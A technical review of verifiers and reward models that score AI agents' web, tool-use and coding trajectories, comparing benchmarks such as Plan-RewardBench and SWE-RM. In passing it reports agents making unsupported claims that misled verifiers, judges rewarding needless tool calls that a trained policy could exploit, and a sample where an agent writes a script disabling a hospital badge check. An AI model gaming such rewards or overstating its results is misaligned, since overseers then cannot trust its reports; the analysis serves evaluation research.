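Newer evaluators of computer-use agents, usually called verifiers, work in several steps rather than reading a trajectory once. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research built the Universal Verifier around a list of success criteria. A language model writes the criteria from the task alone, so it can't adapt them to what the agent did. The system then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the attempt with and without the screenshots to expose unsupported claims, and checks separately for unrequested side effects. Verifying a typical attempt with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls.

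The verifier gives separate process and outcome scores. An agent that does everything right but hits a login wall can get a perfect process score and still fail on outcome.

To test it, Rosset and colleagues collected human labels for 140 web trajectories from their own annotators and 106 from annotators at the company Browserbase. The table shows false-positive rates (FPR), the share of real successes each verifier missed, and kappa with the human outcome labels. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier judges, tested with their original models and with the one the Universal Verifier uses, GPT-5.2:

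| Verifier | Microsoft: FPR | Missed | Kappa | Browserbase: FPR | Missed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

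Rosset and colleagues attribute the gains to the verifier's design rather than the underlying model. This is mostly right for kappa, but a newer model alone cut WebVoyager's false-positive rate on the Microsoft set from 45% to 10%. They used that set to develop the verifier, so the Browserbase results better indicate how it performs on new tasks.

Annotators labeled the Browserbase attempts on their own, then could change their labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. The table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39 and it missed 62% of the successes, though its false-positive rate was only 5%. Two annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.57 before seeing the verifier's output. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the revised labels.

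Annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 33 of them to agree with the verifier. Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. In one case, an agent searching for the cheapest used Porsche 911 had applied all the right filters, and the annotator approved its work without noticing a cheaper listing still visible in the results. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the data don't show which changes happened for that reason.

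Even with the 8% false-positive rate, many of the trajectories the Universal Verifier accepts are failures. The Browserbase figures imply that only about one attempt in six succeeded, so the verifier's precision is a little over 60%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, give the verifier access to the computer after the agent has finished. It can read files, query databases and inspect the screen, so it could simply look up the size of a compressed image. If the evidence doesn't settle the question, it gives no verdict. Using Gemini 3 Flash, they compared it with a judge that reads the recorded observations and with an automatically written checking script. False-positive rates were as follows:

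| Test set | Judge | Script | VeriCUA | Attempts on which VeriCUA gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

Attempts without a verdict count as rejected, which lowers both VeriCUA's false-positive rate and its recall. When VeriCUA gave a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. But the reference labels come from the test sets' rules. If these rules reject valid solutions as often as the web rules did, some of the false positives are real successes.

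Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on human-labeled recordings from the OSReward benchmark, where it could not inspect the computer. It matched the human labels on 87.2% of the trajectories, compared with 82.2% for a single-pass judge. On the hard subset, agreement was 70.4%, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised it only to 73.1%.

The source of the labels may also affect which method looks best. *OS-Themis* (2026), which checks an attempt milestone by milestone, reports an average accuracy gain of 18.8% over an earlier judge on 1,409 trajectories labelled by benchmark rules. In Sun and colleagues' test, which used human labels, it scored 80.2%, two points below the single-pass judge. The two tests also differ in their models and baselines, but the comparison with human labels is more relevant to a developer choosing a verifier to replace human judges.

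## Plan-RewardBench: comparing whole tool-use trajectories

The verifiers for web and desktop agents decide whether one attempt succeeded. A developer with several attempts at the same task also needs to know which is best, even if all of them succeeded or all failed. One agent may have run an unnecessary search, while another invented a figure after a tool failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues from Nanjing University and Alibaba introduced Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for such comparisons, in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (April 2026).

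Each of the 1,171 items contains a catalogue of tools, the user's messages and two trajectories, which include the tools' outputs. The items belong to four families. In complex planning, the agent must complete a request with several parts. In error recovery, a tool fails or returns nothing useful. In tool irrelevance, no available tool can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit the limitation. In safety refusal, the agent must refuse a harmful request without refusing harmless ones.

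| Split | Pairs | Mean turns | Mean tokens, preferred | Mean tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 144 | 7.1 | 1,186 | 1,247 |
| Planning, single-turn, hard | 158 | 13.5 | 4,340 | 4,355 |
| Planning, multi-turn, easy | 109 | 11.9 | 3,405 | 3,431 |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 73 | 20.9 | 6,523 | 6,554 |
| Error recovery | 361 | 15.4 | 4,545 | 4,462 |
| Tool irrelevance | 275 | 2.2 | 1,363 | 1,358 |
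| Safety refusal | 51 | 8.3 | 1,219 | 2,233 |

The turn counts evidently include tool calls and their results, since even "single-turn" planning averages at least seven turns.

### Natural and edited near-misses

The tasks come from Toucan, a public tool-use dataset with real tool outputs. Wang and colleagues had several models attempt them again, and about 70% of the trajectories in the benchmark are unedited attempts. Another 8% contain errors that a program inserted, such as a changed budget or a repeated failed call. The remaining 22% are good attempts that language models edited slightly. These edits change only the text the user sees, not the tool calls or outputs.

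Planted errors can make a judge look better than it is if nobody checks how it treats the clean version. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, put faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It could not have detected anything, because its input was identical for the clean runs and it flagged those at the same rate. Mohammadi recommends reporting the difference:

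paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Here the difference is zero. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of the 100 clean runs.

A pairwise benchmark avoids this problem, because a judge that finds fault with everything still has to choose one of the two trajectories. But Plan-RewardBench doesn't report accuracy separately for natural and edited negatives, so we can't tell whether some judges are detecting signs of editing instead of the error.

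### Labels from a panel of language models

Three LLM judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5, using a rubric for its family, and the median becomes its score. Under the planning rubric, a trajectory scores 1 if it attributes a fact to a tool that never returned it, while one or two redundant calls lower an otherwise perfect trajectory to a 4. Cases are reviewed further if the judges differ by 2 points or more, disagree about a serious fault or give tied scores. Wang and colleagues then pair a high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one and keep the pair only if a direct comparison confirms the order.

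The paper lists only two judges for all these stages, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Either one of them voted twice or the list is incomplete. The final check also seems to depend on the same two models, so an error they share could pass every stage.

Two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs, including all 51 safety pairs. Their kappa was 0.86 for safety, 0.81 for tool irrelevance, 0.75 for recovery and 0.71 for planning. If the preferred trajectory was equally likely to come first or second, a kappa of 0.71 means that they agreed on about 86% of planning pairs. Kappa here measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not with the panel, though Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation that the labels are reliable. They don't report how often the final human choice matched the label, though they could have, because a third annotator settled the disagreements.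 If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a judge that was truly right 75% of the time would score 70%.

In one of the paper's examples, the two trajectories differ only slightly. A user in Tampa Bay asks about an approaching storm, but the agent has only tools for finding wallpaper. In both trajectories, the agent offers to check the weather with "other tools" that don't exist. The panel prefers the one that stops there, because in the other the agent also asks which weather website the user likes, though a person might reasonably call this a tie.

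### No evaluator reaches 70% on average

Wang and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges, three generative reward models and six scalar ones. The table shows pairwise accuracy for a selection (in per cent). The average covers all seven splits:

| Evaluator | Kind | Planning, single-turn easy | Planning, multi-turn hard | Recovery | Irrelevance | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | LLM judge | 84.6 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
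| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 81.1 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 75.6 | 78.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | LLM judge | 83.9 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | LLM judge | 82.5 | 64.7 | 74.9 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 66.8 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 75.2 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 61.2 | 60.3 | 66.5 |
| INF-ORM-70B | Scalar | 79.9 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 64.9 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 66.5 |
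| QRM-27B | Scalar | 55.6 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 56.9 | 54.9 | 52.8 |

Qwen-Plus has the highest average at 69.96%, followed by the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM at 69.21%. The difference is too small to rank them. The average gives the 51 safety pairs as much weight as the 361 recovery pairs. Weighted by the number of pairs, the two models score about 71% and 70%. The paper has no results for newer judges such as GPT-5.6, which did well on long documents.

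Plan-RewardBench puts scalar models and judges on more equal terms than TRBench-BFCL, which required a judge to be right about a pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues also show judges each pair in both orders, but they average the results, so guessing scores 50% for every kind of model.

Despite the cancellation problem, INF-ORM ranks whole attempts far better than chance. But it may rely mostly on the end of each attempt, where an agent often reports what went wrong. Pairs of attempts with different steps but identical final messages would test this.

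Size alone doesn't help. QRM-27B is close to chance on most splits. Its base model's 8K context window can't be the main reason, because QRM-27B scored only 55.6% on easy planning pairs, whose attempts are about 1,200 tokens each and fit within that window.

The evaluators' scores differ most on safety refusal. The scalar models scored between 49.0% and 58.5%, while GPT-5 scored 84.8%. With only 51 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 36% and 64%, so none of the scalar models is clearly better than guessing. Qwen-Plus isn't either, but GPT-5 is.

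Length may have contributed to this result. In the other six splits, preferred and rejected attempts have nearly the same average length, but rejected safety attempts are almost twice as long as preferred ones, presumably because helping with a harmful request takes more words than refusing it. This gap would raise the safety accuracy of a judge that favoured short attempts and lower that of a reward model that had learned from chat data to favour long, helpful answers. Accuracy on safety pairs of similar length would show how much of the difference comes from judging safety.

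Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help on every split either. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B scored 13 points higher than the ordinary version on safety and 8 points higher on tool irrelevance, but 12 points lower on easy single-turn planning pairs and 11 points lower on hard ones. Planning labels can depend on a single redundant call, and a judge that reasons at length may give other things more weight.

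Some of the evaluated models also helped to create the data. Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 generated trajectories, and GPT-5 made small edits. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists favouring their own outputs as a known fault of LLM judges. Wang and colleagues kept the generators off the labelling panel, but Qwen-Plus could still favour its own trajectories when evaluated, which would raise its accuracy if those trajectories were more often labelled as preferred. Any such advantage is probably small, since INF-ORM and DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated nothing, scored within a point of Qwen-Plus. Scoring each judge without its own trajectories would show whether the advantage exists.

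### What misleads the judges

Wang and colleagues examined the judges' errors and describe several recurring patterns, though they don't say how often each occurs.

Weaker judges lose track of changed instructions. Suppose a user asks for a hotel under 200 euros and later lowers the limit to 150. One agent books a room for 180 euros, and all its tool calls succeed. Another agent respects the new limit, finds nothing and says so. A judge that gives credit for completed calls will prefer the first agent, even though its booking exceeds the new limit.

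Judges also tend to reward needless tool calls, which Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". In tool-irrelevance pairs, they often prefer an agent that called tools unnecessarily to one that answered directly and efficiently. A policy trained on these verdicts could raise its reward by adding unnecessary calls. The bias also makes judges less accurate in planning, where redundant calls are among the most common faults. In one planning pair, both agents add 5, 10 and 15, use the total in an equation and get every answer right. The rejected agent later calls the tool for the same sum again, which lowers its score from 5 to 4.

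*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing for this bias directly by adding redundant steps to a correct trajectory and counting how often a judge prefers the longer version, but it reports no results for agents. In a similar test on text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi.

In error recovery, judges often give credit for any retry, even an identical one that has no reason to work. In one example, which involves painting a rectangle, the preferred agent leaves out a colour value, reads the error message, adds the value and succeeds. The rejected agent also repairs a faulty call, but when it requests the finished picture and gets only a header line, it repeats the same request before reporting partial success. The panel marks it down for repeating the request unchanged.

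The label may be unfair in this case. The preferred agent's first request for the picture returned the same header line, and the agent ended by announcing that the picture was ready. The published transcripts are abbreviated, so image data may have followed the header, but if none did, the rejected agent was more honest.

Judges also often fail to penalise a violation at the end of a trajectory when it follows many helpful turns, although the rubric scores each trajectory by its worst safety outcome. In one safety pair, a user spends a long conversation fixing a hospital's computer problems, then asks for a script to disable a badge check on the kiosks. One agent refuses and suggests requesting an emergency exception, while the other writes the script. Judges also tend to prefer an agent that refuses because it "lacks the tools" to one that explains why the request is unsafe. This preference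 is risky because the excuse no longer applies once the agent has the tools.

### Long in tokens or long in turns

Wang and colleagues find that accuracy is fairly stable for inputs below 4K tokens but drops sharply above 32K, where several evaluators do worse than chance. Accuracy falls most steeply for the pairwise judges and more gradually for the scalar models. A likely reason is that the judges read two trajectories at once. If each trajectory is 17K tokens long, a judge reads about 34K tokens at once, while a scalar model reads 17K.

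The group above 32K tokens is puzzling, because the longest single input in the benchmark's statistics is 29,622 tokens, including the tool catalogue. Lengths can exceed 32K only if they combine the two trajectories or were counted with a different tokenizer. If the plot for scalar models also uses combined lengths, each input to these models is only about half the length shown.

Few inputs exceed 32K tokens, even with both attempts combined. The average recovery pair has about 9,000 tokens, and in four of the seven splits the longest preferred and longest rejected attempts together stay below 32K. The paper doesn't report how many pairs are in the top group. If there were ten, a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would score below 50% about one time in six. The sharp drop in accuracy above 32K is therefore weak evidence, although the proposed explanation is plausible.

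Accuracy by number of turns looks different (in per cent):

| Turns | LLM judges | Scalar models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 3.4 |
| 6–15 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| 16–20 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 7.0 |
| 21–30 | 64.2 | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| 31 or more | 65.8 | 52.0 | 13.8 |

Both kinds of evaluator do best at 16 to 20 turns. Beyond 30 turns, the scalar models are close to chance, while the judges remain at 65.8%.

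A trajectory with many turns needn't have many tokens, so judges can do worse on long inputs and still do better on many turns. The hard multi-turn attempts average about 310 tokens per turn. At that rate, a 40-turn attempt has about 12,500 tokens and a pair about 25,000, still below the range where judges' performance collapses. With a few large tool outputs, five turns could be just as long. Judges may handle many turns better because they can write down which instruction still applies before they choose, while a scalar model has to reduce the whole record directly to one number.

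As on Long-RewardBench, the mix of tasks also changes with length. Tool-irrelevance pairs average 2.2 turns and make up much of the shortest group. The judges average only about 61% on them, which helps explain why the shortest trajectories seem hard. Safety pairs have up to 39 turns, and scalar models are near chance on safety overall. If the averages weight each task family in a group equally, a few long safety pairs could account for much of the 13.8-point gap. There is no such gap on the hard multi-turn planning pairs, which have a median of 20 turns. The scalar models average 59.4% on these and the judges 58.1%.

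The turn figures are also inconsistent. In the first four groups, the paper's overall accuracy is midway between those of the two kinds of evaluator, but in the last group it is 57.5%, while the midpoint would be 58.9%. The judges' scores are also lower than the main results would suggest. They average about 66% over all pairs but only 60% to 63% in the two shortest groups, which contain more than half of the pairs. The paper may have weighted the groups differently or used a different set of judges.

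A controlled test would take one pair of trajectories and make two longer versions, one with irrelevant text added to the tool outputs and one with the same content spread over more turns. Because the task is the same in both, any difference in accuracy between them would come from how the pair was lengthened.

### Separate scores or direct comparisons

Scoring each trajectory on its own would halve the input, but the scores may be too similar to be useful. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As a policy improves, its attempts become more alike, and an LLM judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In one example from training, repeated scores for the same trajectory varied about as much as scores for different trajectories.

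GRPO amplifies this noise because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 get credits of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 give the same credits. A difference of 0.02 that may be pure noise therefore changes the policy as much as a difference of 0.6.

Direct comparison avoids the narrow range of scores, but it depends on the opponent. In the research-agent training described in *QUEST* (2026), roughly half of the reports received about 1 when scored separately. Comparing each report with one by a stronger teacher model was no better, because the verdict was "lose" almost every time and the policy again had nothing to learn from.

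Zhang and colleagues instead compare a policy's attempts with one another. Comparing every pair among N attempts takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 120 for 16 attempts. They use a tournament that seeds the attempts by comparing each with one reference attempt, then runs knockout rounds. This takes 2(N − 1) comparisons, or 30 for 16 attempts, and they report almost the same ranking accuracy as comparing every pair.

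Each pair of trajectories needs to be judged in both orders. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) analyses a training run in which the judge preferred the trajectory shown first about 60% of the time. If position decides a share p of the verdicts and the rest split evenly, then p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.6, so p is 20%. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the verdicts that position decides are still right only half the time.

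Seeing two candidates together can also make a judge more easily swayed by irrelevant differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that when an answer became more assertive, wordy or flattering, pairwise preferences changed more often than scores given to each answer separately. Plan-RewardBench limits such differences by including negatives that resemble good attempts in style. In practice, candidates may differ much more in style, so a pairwise judge could be less reliable than its benchmark score suggests.

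Wang and colleagues suspect that LLM judges would be even less reliable if they scored trajectories one at a time during reinforcement learning. But they tested LLM judges only on pairs, so their results don't show whether the same judge works better when comparing pairs or scoring single trajectories.

### Choosing the best of four attempts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the evaluators improve an agent's results. A Qwen3-32B agent made four attempts at each task in version 4 of BFCL. Each evaluator chose one attempt, and BFCL's official checker scored the choice:

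| Selection | Overall | Agentic tasks | Multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 48.71 | 21.53 | 47.87 |
| Random choice | 49.32 | 22.09 | 48.46 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 49.41 | 22.28 | 48.63 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 52.13 | 25.37 | 50.79 |
| RRM-32B | 52.35 | 25.60 | 51.10 |
| Qwen-Max | 54.19 | 27.18 | 52.93 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.14 | 28.12 | 53.81 |
| Perfect choice | 61.47 | 33.82 | 59.38 |

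Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain over the first attempt and raised multi-turn accuracy by almost 6 points. IBM's ToolRM-14B raised multi-turn accuracy by only 1.3 points when choosing among 32 answers from a Qwen3-32B model, though the two experiments used different set-ups.

The same agent made all four attempts, so a judge's preference for its own outputs can't explain these gains. They are better evidence for Qwen-Plus as a judge than its narrow lead on the benchmark is.

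The five evaluators rank almost the same as on Plan-RewardBench, but the test leaves out INF-ORM-70B, the scalar model that nearly matched Qwen-Plus there. Including it would show whether a scalar model can choose equally well with fewer calls. It would need one call for each of the four trajectories, whereas a judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 12 calls, each with two trajectories.

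## SWE-RM and earlier verifiers: scoring software-engineering agents

A coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software repository. It searches files, edits code and runs commands, often over dozens of steps, then proposes a set of changes called a patch. Hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from Python projects. Some of its tests fail until the agent fixes the bug, and others check that the patch breaks nothing else (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

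New bug reports rarely come with such tests, and preparing them takes a lot of work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) spent about 200 hours of human work getting the software and its tests to run for SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks described in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Without tests, a verifier has to predict from the trajectory whether the patch would pass.

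### Learned verifiers and generated tests

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to read the problem, the trajectory and the patch, then answer YES or NO. They used 1,318 successful attempts and as many failures, labelled by running the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, best-of-N selection gave these results (problems solved, in per cent):

| Attempts | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
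|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 29.8 | 37.8 |
| 16 | 32.0 | 42.8 |

The verifier achieved about half of the possible gain, but it needed training on attempts by the agent it was scoring. When Pan and colleagues trained a verifier only on attempts by Claude and GPT-4o, the success rate of its selections stalled at around 22%.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned verifier of this kind with one that runs new tests, written for the bug by a second agent, and counts how many each patch passes. With 26 attempts per problem, the learned verifier raised accuracy from 34.4% to 42.8%, and the test-based verifier raised it to 43.7%. Combining the two gave 51.0%. Always picking a correct patch when there was one would have given 64.4%.

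The combination keeps only the patches with the highest learned scores and ranks them by

combined score = number of generated tests passed + learned score

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties. Ties are common because on most problems fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug or rejected even the reference solution. A few were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones. First dropping patches with low learned scores limits the damage from such tests.

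The project's existing regression tests, which check for broken features, raised the learned verifier's accuracy from 42.9% to 47.4%. This was more than half of the total improvement, and a developer who already has a test suite can get it without new tests.

### The patch or the path to it

Only the patch determines whether the tests pass, but learned verifiers also use the path to it. Jain and colleagues trained versions with parts of the input missing:

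| Input | Accuracy on single attempts (%) | Best-of-26 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| The same without the agent's thoughts | 68.8 | 41.4 |
| Patch only | 68.0 | 37.6 |

They conclude that verifiers rely heavily on the agent's thoughts, which can be misleading. When a verifier accepted one failed attempt, its attention was highest on the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. Web-agent judges made similar mistakes when they relied on the agent's account.

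The best-of-26 results suggest that the rest of the trajectory matters more than the agent's thoughts. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 points, or seven problems, while removing everything except the patch lowered it by 5.2. The rest of the trajectory includes the surrounding code and the output of the agent's own test runs. These are legitimate evidence that a verifier should use, but it shouldn't accept the agent's summary of them without checking.

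### SWE-RM: reading the whole attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, scaled up the yes-or-no design. Their verifier has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It reads the full trajectory and the patch, and its score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

score = P(YES) / ( P(YES) + P(NO) )

If P(YES) is 0.60 and P(NO) is 0.15, the score is 0.80. Like a scalar reward model, SWE-RM returns one number and writes no reasoning.

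Its training loss differs from Bradley–Terry, however. Each attempt has its own label, and the loss is roughly −log(score) for a success and −log(1 − score) for a failure. There are no pairs in which a constant added to both scores could cancel, so the loss ties scores for different tasks to one scale.

SWE-RM accepts inputs of up to 256K tokens, compared with 32K for SWE-Gym's verifier. The table shows how many attempts fit into each window, and the accuracy of choosing among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, an Alibaba coding model that solves 67.0% of the problems in one attempt:

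| Context window | Attempts that fit (%) | Best-of-32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 32K | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| 64K | 88.3 | 70.6 |
| 128K | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| 256K | 100 | 74.4 |

With a 32K window, the verifier can choose among only about four of the 32 attempts on average. Most of the improvement up to 128K probably comes from scoring more attempts, so the table doesn't show how well SWE-RM judges the longest ones. The last 1.4 points of improvement are harder to explain, since only 0.5% more attempts fit in the window.

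Shum and colleagues compared SWE-RM with earlier verifiers on attempts by three agents (best-of-32, in per cent):

| Verifier | Method | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Runs tests | 42.4 | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| SWE-Gym | Learned | 41.6 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| DeepSWE | Runs tests | 44.2 | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| DeepSWE | Learned | 44.6 | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | Learned | 48.8 | 62.0 | 74.6 |

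Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves 51.6% in one attempt, so several of the earlier verifiers were hardly better than no selection. SWE-RM leads the next-best verifier by about 7 points on the two Qwen agents, which also supplied some of its training data. Its 4-point lead on OpenHands-LM is a better guide to its performance on an unfamiliar agent.

### Discrimination and calibration

Best-of-N depends only on which attempt comes first. In reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects the policy, so Shum and colleagues added two measures.

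AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A verifier is well calibrated when its scores match success rates, so that about 70% of the attempts it scores near 0.7 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between mean score and success rate across ten score ranges, weighted by the number of attempts in each range.

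Suppose three verifiers, X, Y and Z, score the same six attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Result | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Success | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Success | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | Failure | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 5 | Failure | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.92 |
| 6 | Failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| AUC | | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ECE | | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

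All three score attempt 1 highest, so they perform equally at best-of-6. As a training reward, Y would reinforce two failures and discourage two successes. Z scores every attempt above 0.9 although only half succeed, so it is poorly calibrated, but it ranks every success above every failure.

### Equal at selection, different in training

Shum and colleagues found that two early verifiers, A and B, raised best-of-N accuracy by similar amounts (4.7 and 4.5 points) but had different effects as training rewards. The policy improved steadily with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

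This shows that verifiers with equal selection results can differ in their value for training. It doesn't show that AUC or calibration caused the difference, because the verifiers' training data also differed. A's data came from several agents and sources, with two successes for every failure. B's data came from one source and contained only Claude's attempts, with four failures for every success. The policy being trained was a Qwen model, so B may have failed because Qwen's attempts were unfamiliar to it.

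The case for calibration is weaker than the case for AUC. The paper's theoretical argument uses each score directly as the reward, but its experiments use GRPO's group-based credit, which doesn't depend on the overall level or spread of the scores. Z's scores are X's scores divided by ten, with 0.9 then added, so X and Z give every attempt the same credit, from +1.29 down to −1.29. This kind of miscalibration therefore has no effect on training. To test other kinds, Shum and colleagues could distort one verifier's scores without changing their order and train a policy with each version.

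Calibration matters when a developer accepts the first attempt that scores above a fixed threshold, or adds the score to another reward. Z's scores span only 0.08, so they would make little difference if added to a bonus of 1 for passing tests.

The mix of successes and failures in the training data affects calibration much more than selection. AUC also changes little, by less than 0.03 for either Qwen agent:

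| Successes to failures | Best-of-32, Flash (%) | Best-of-32, Max (%) | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 61.0 | 69.4 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

Shum and colleagues recommend training the verifier on two successful attempts for every failed one, but the good calibration at this 2:1 ratio may be specific to the agents they tested. At 2:1, 67% of the training attempts are successes, which matches Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate. At 1:8, only 11% are successes, which biases the verifier toward predicting failure, so it scores a strong agent too low. A verifier trained at 2:1 would probably score an agent that solves 20% of its tasks too high.

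The amount of training data mattered for both uses. With fewer than 5,000 trajectories, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because one wrong attempt with an extreme score can spoil the choice. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 trajectories, but the scores of successes and failures were further apart at 100,000. A verifier trained on 500 trajectories had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Mixing data sources had less effect. Training only on SWE-rebench, another set of coding tasks, gave the highest AUC and matched the best mixtures at selection.

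### Good scores from knowing which tasks are easy

Shum and colleagues compute both measures over all tasks together, which limits their value as guides to training. If nine of ten attempts succeed on an easy task and one of ten succeeds on a hard task, a verifier that gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90 and an ECE of zero. But it can't tell attempts at the same task apart, so it is useless for best-of-N, and in group-based training it gives every attempt zero credit.

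This problem may show up in the published results. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier and SWE-RM have similar AUCs (0.776 and 0.783), but their best-of-32 results are 51.2% and 62.0%. The SWE-Gym verifier's smaller context window probably explains part of the gap. Computing AUC within each task and then averaging would give a better measure for both selection and training.

### Adding the score to the test result

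For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score with the tests:

- reward = 1 + score if the patch passes the tests
- reward = score if it fails them
- reward = −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish

A passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one. The score ranks attempts with the same result, so the policy can still learn from a group in which all attempts pass or all fail. It also reduces the effect of mistakes in the tests. A correct patch that the tests wrongly reject may get 0.95, almost as much as the 1.05 that a dubious patch may get for passing.

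The trained policies scored as follows with one attempt per problem (in per cent):

| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8% and tests alone reached 51.8%. The difference is only 15 problems, but the combination also led on the other four benchmarks. Progress with SWE-RM alone was faster at first but then fell behind the combination, so SWE-RM works better as a supplement to tests than as a replacement. The last row is weak evidence about calibration, because that verifier also had only 5,000 training examples, all from another agent.

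### When the tests are wrong

All these verifiers are trained and evaluated on test results. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 problems probably have a lower fault rate, because OpenAI audited the difficult ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

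The most common fault is a test that is too narrow. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch with a different function name fails. Other tests are too broad, such as those for one problem that cover three bugs when the description mentions only one.

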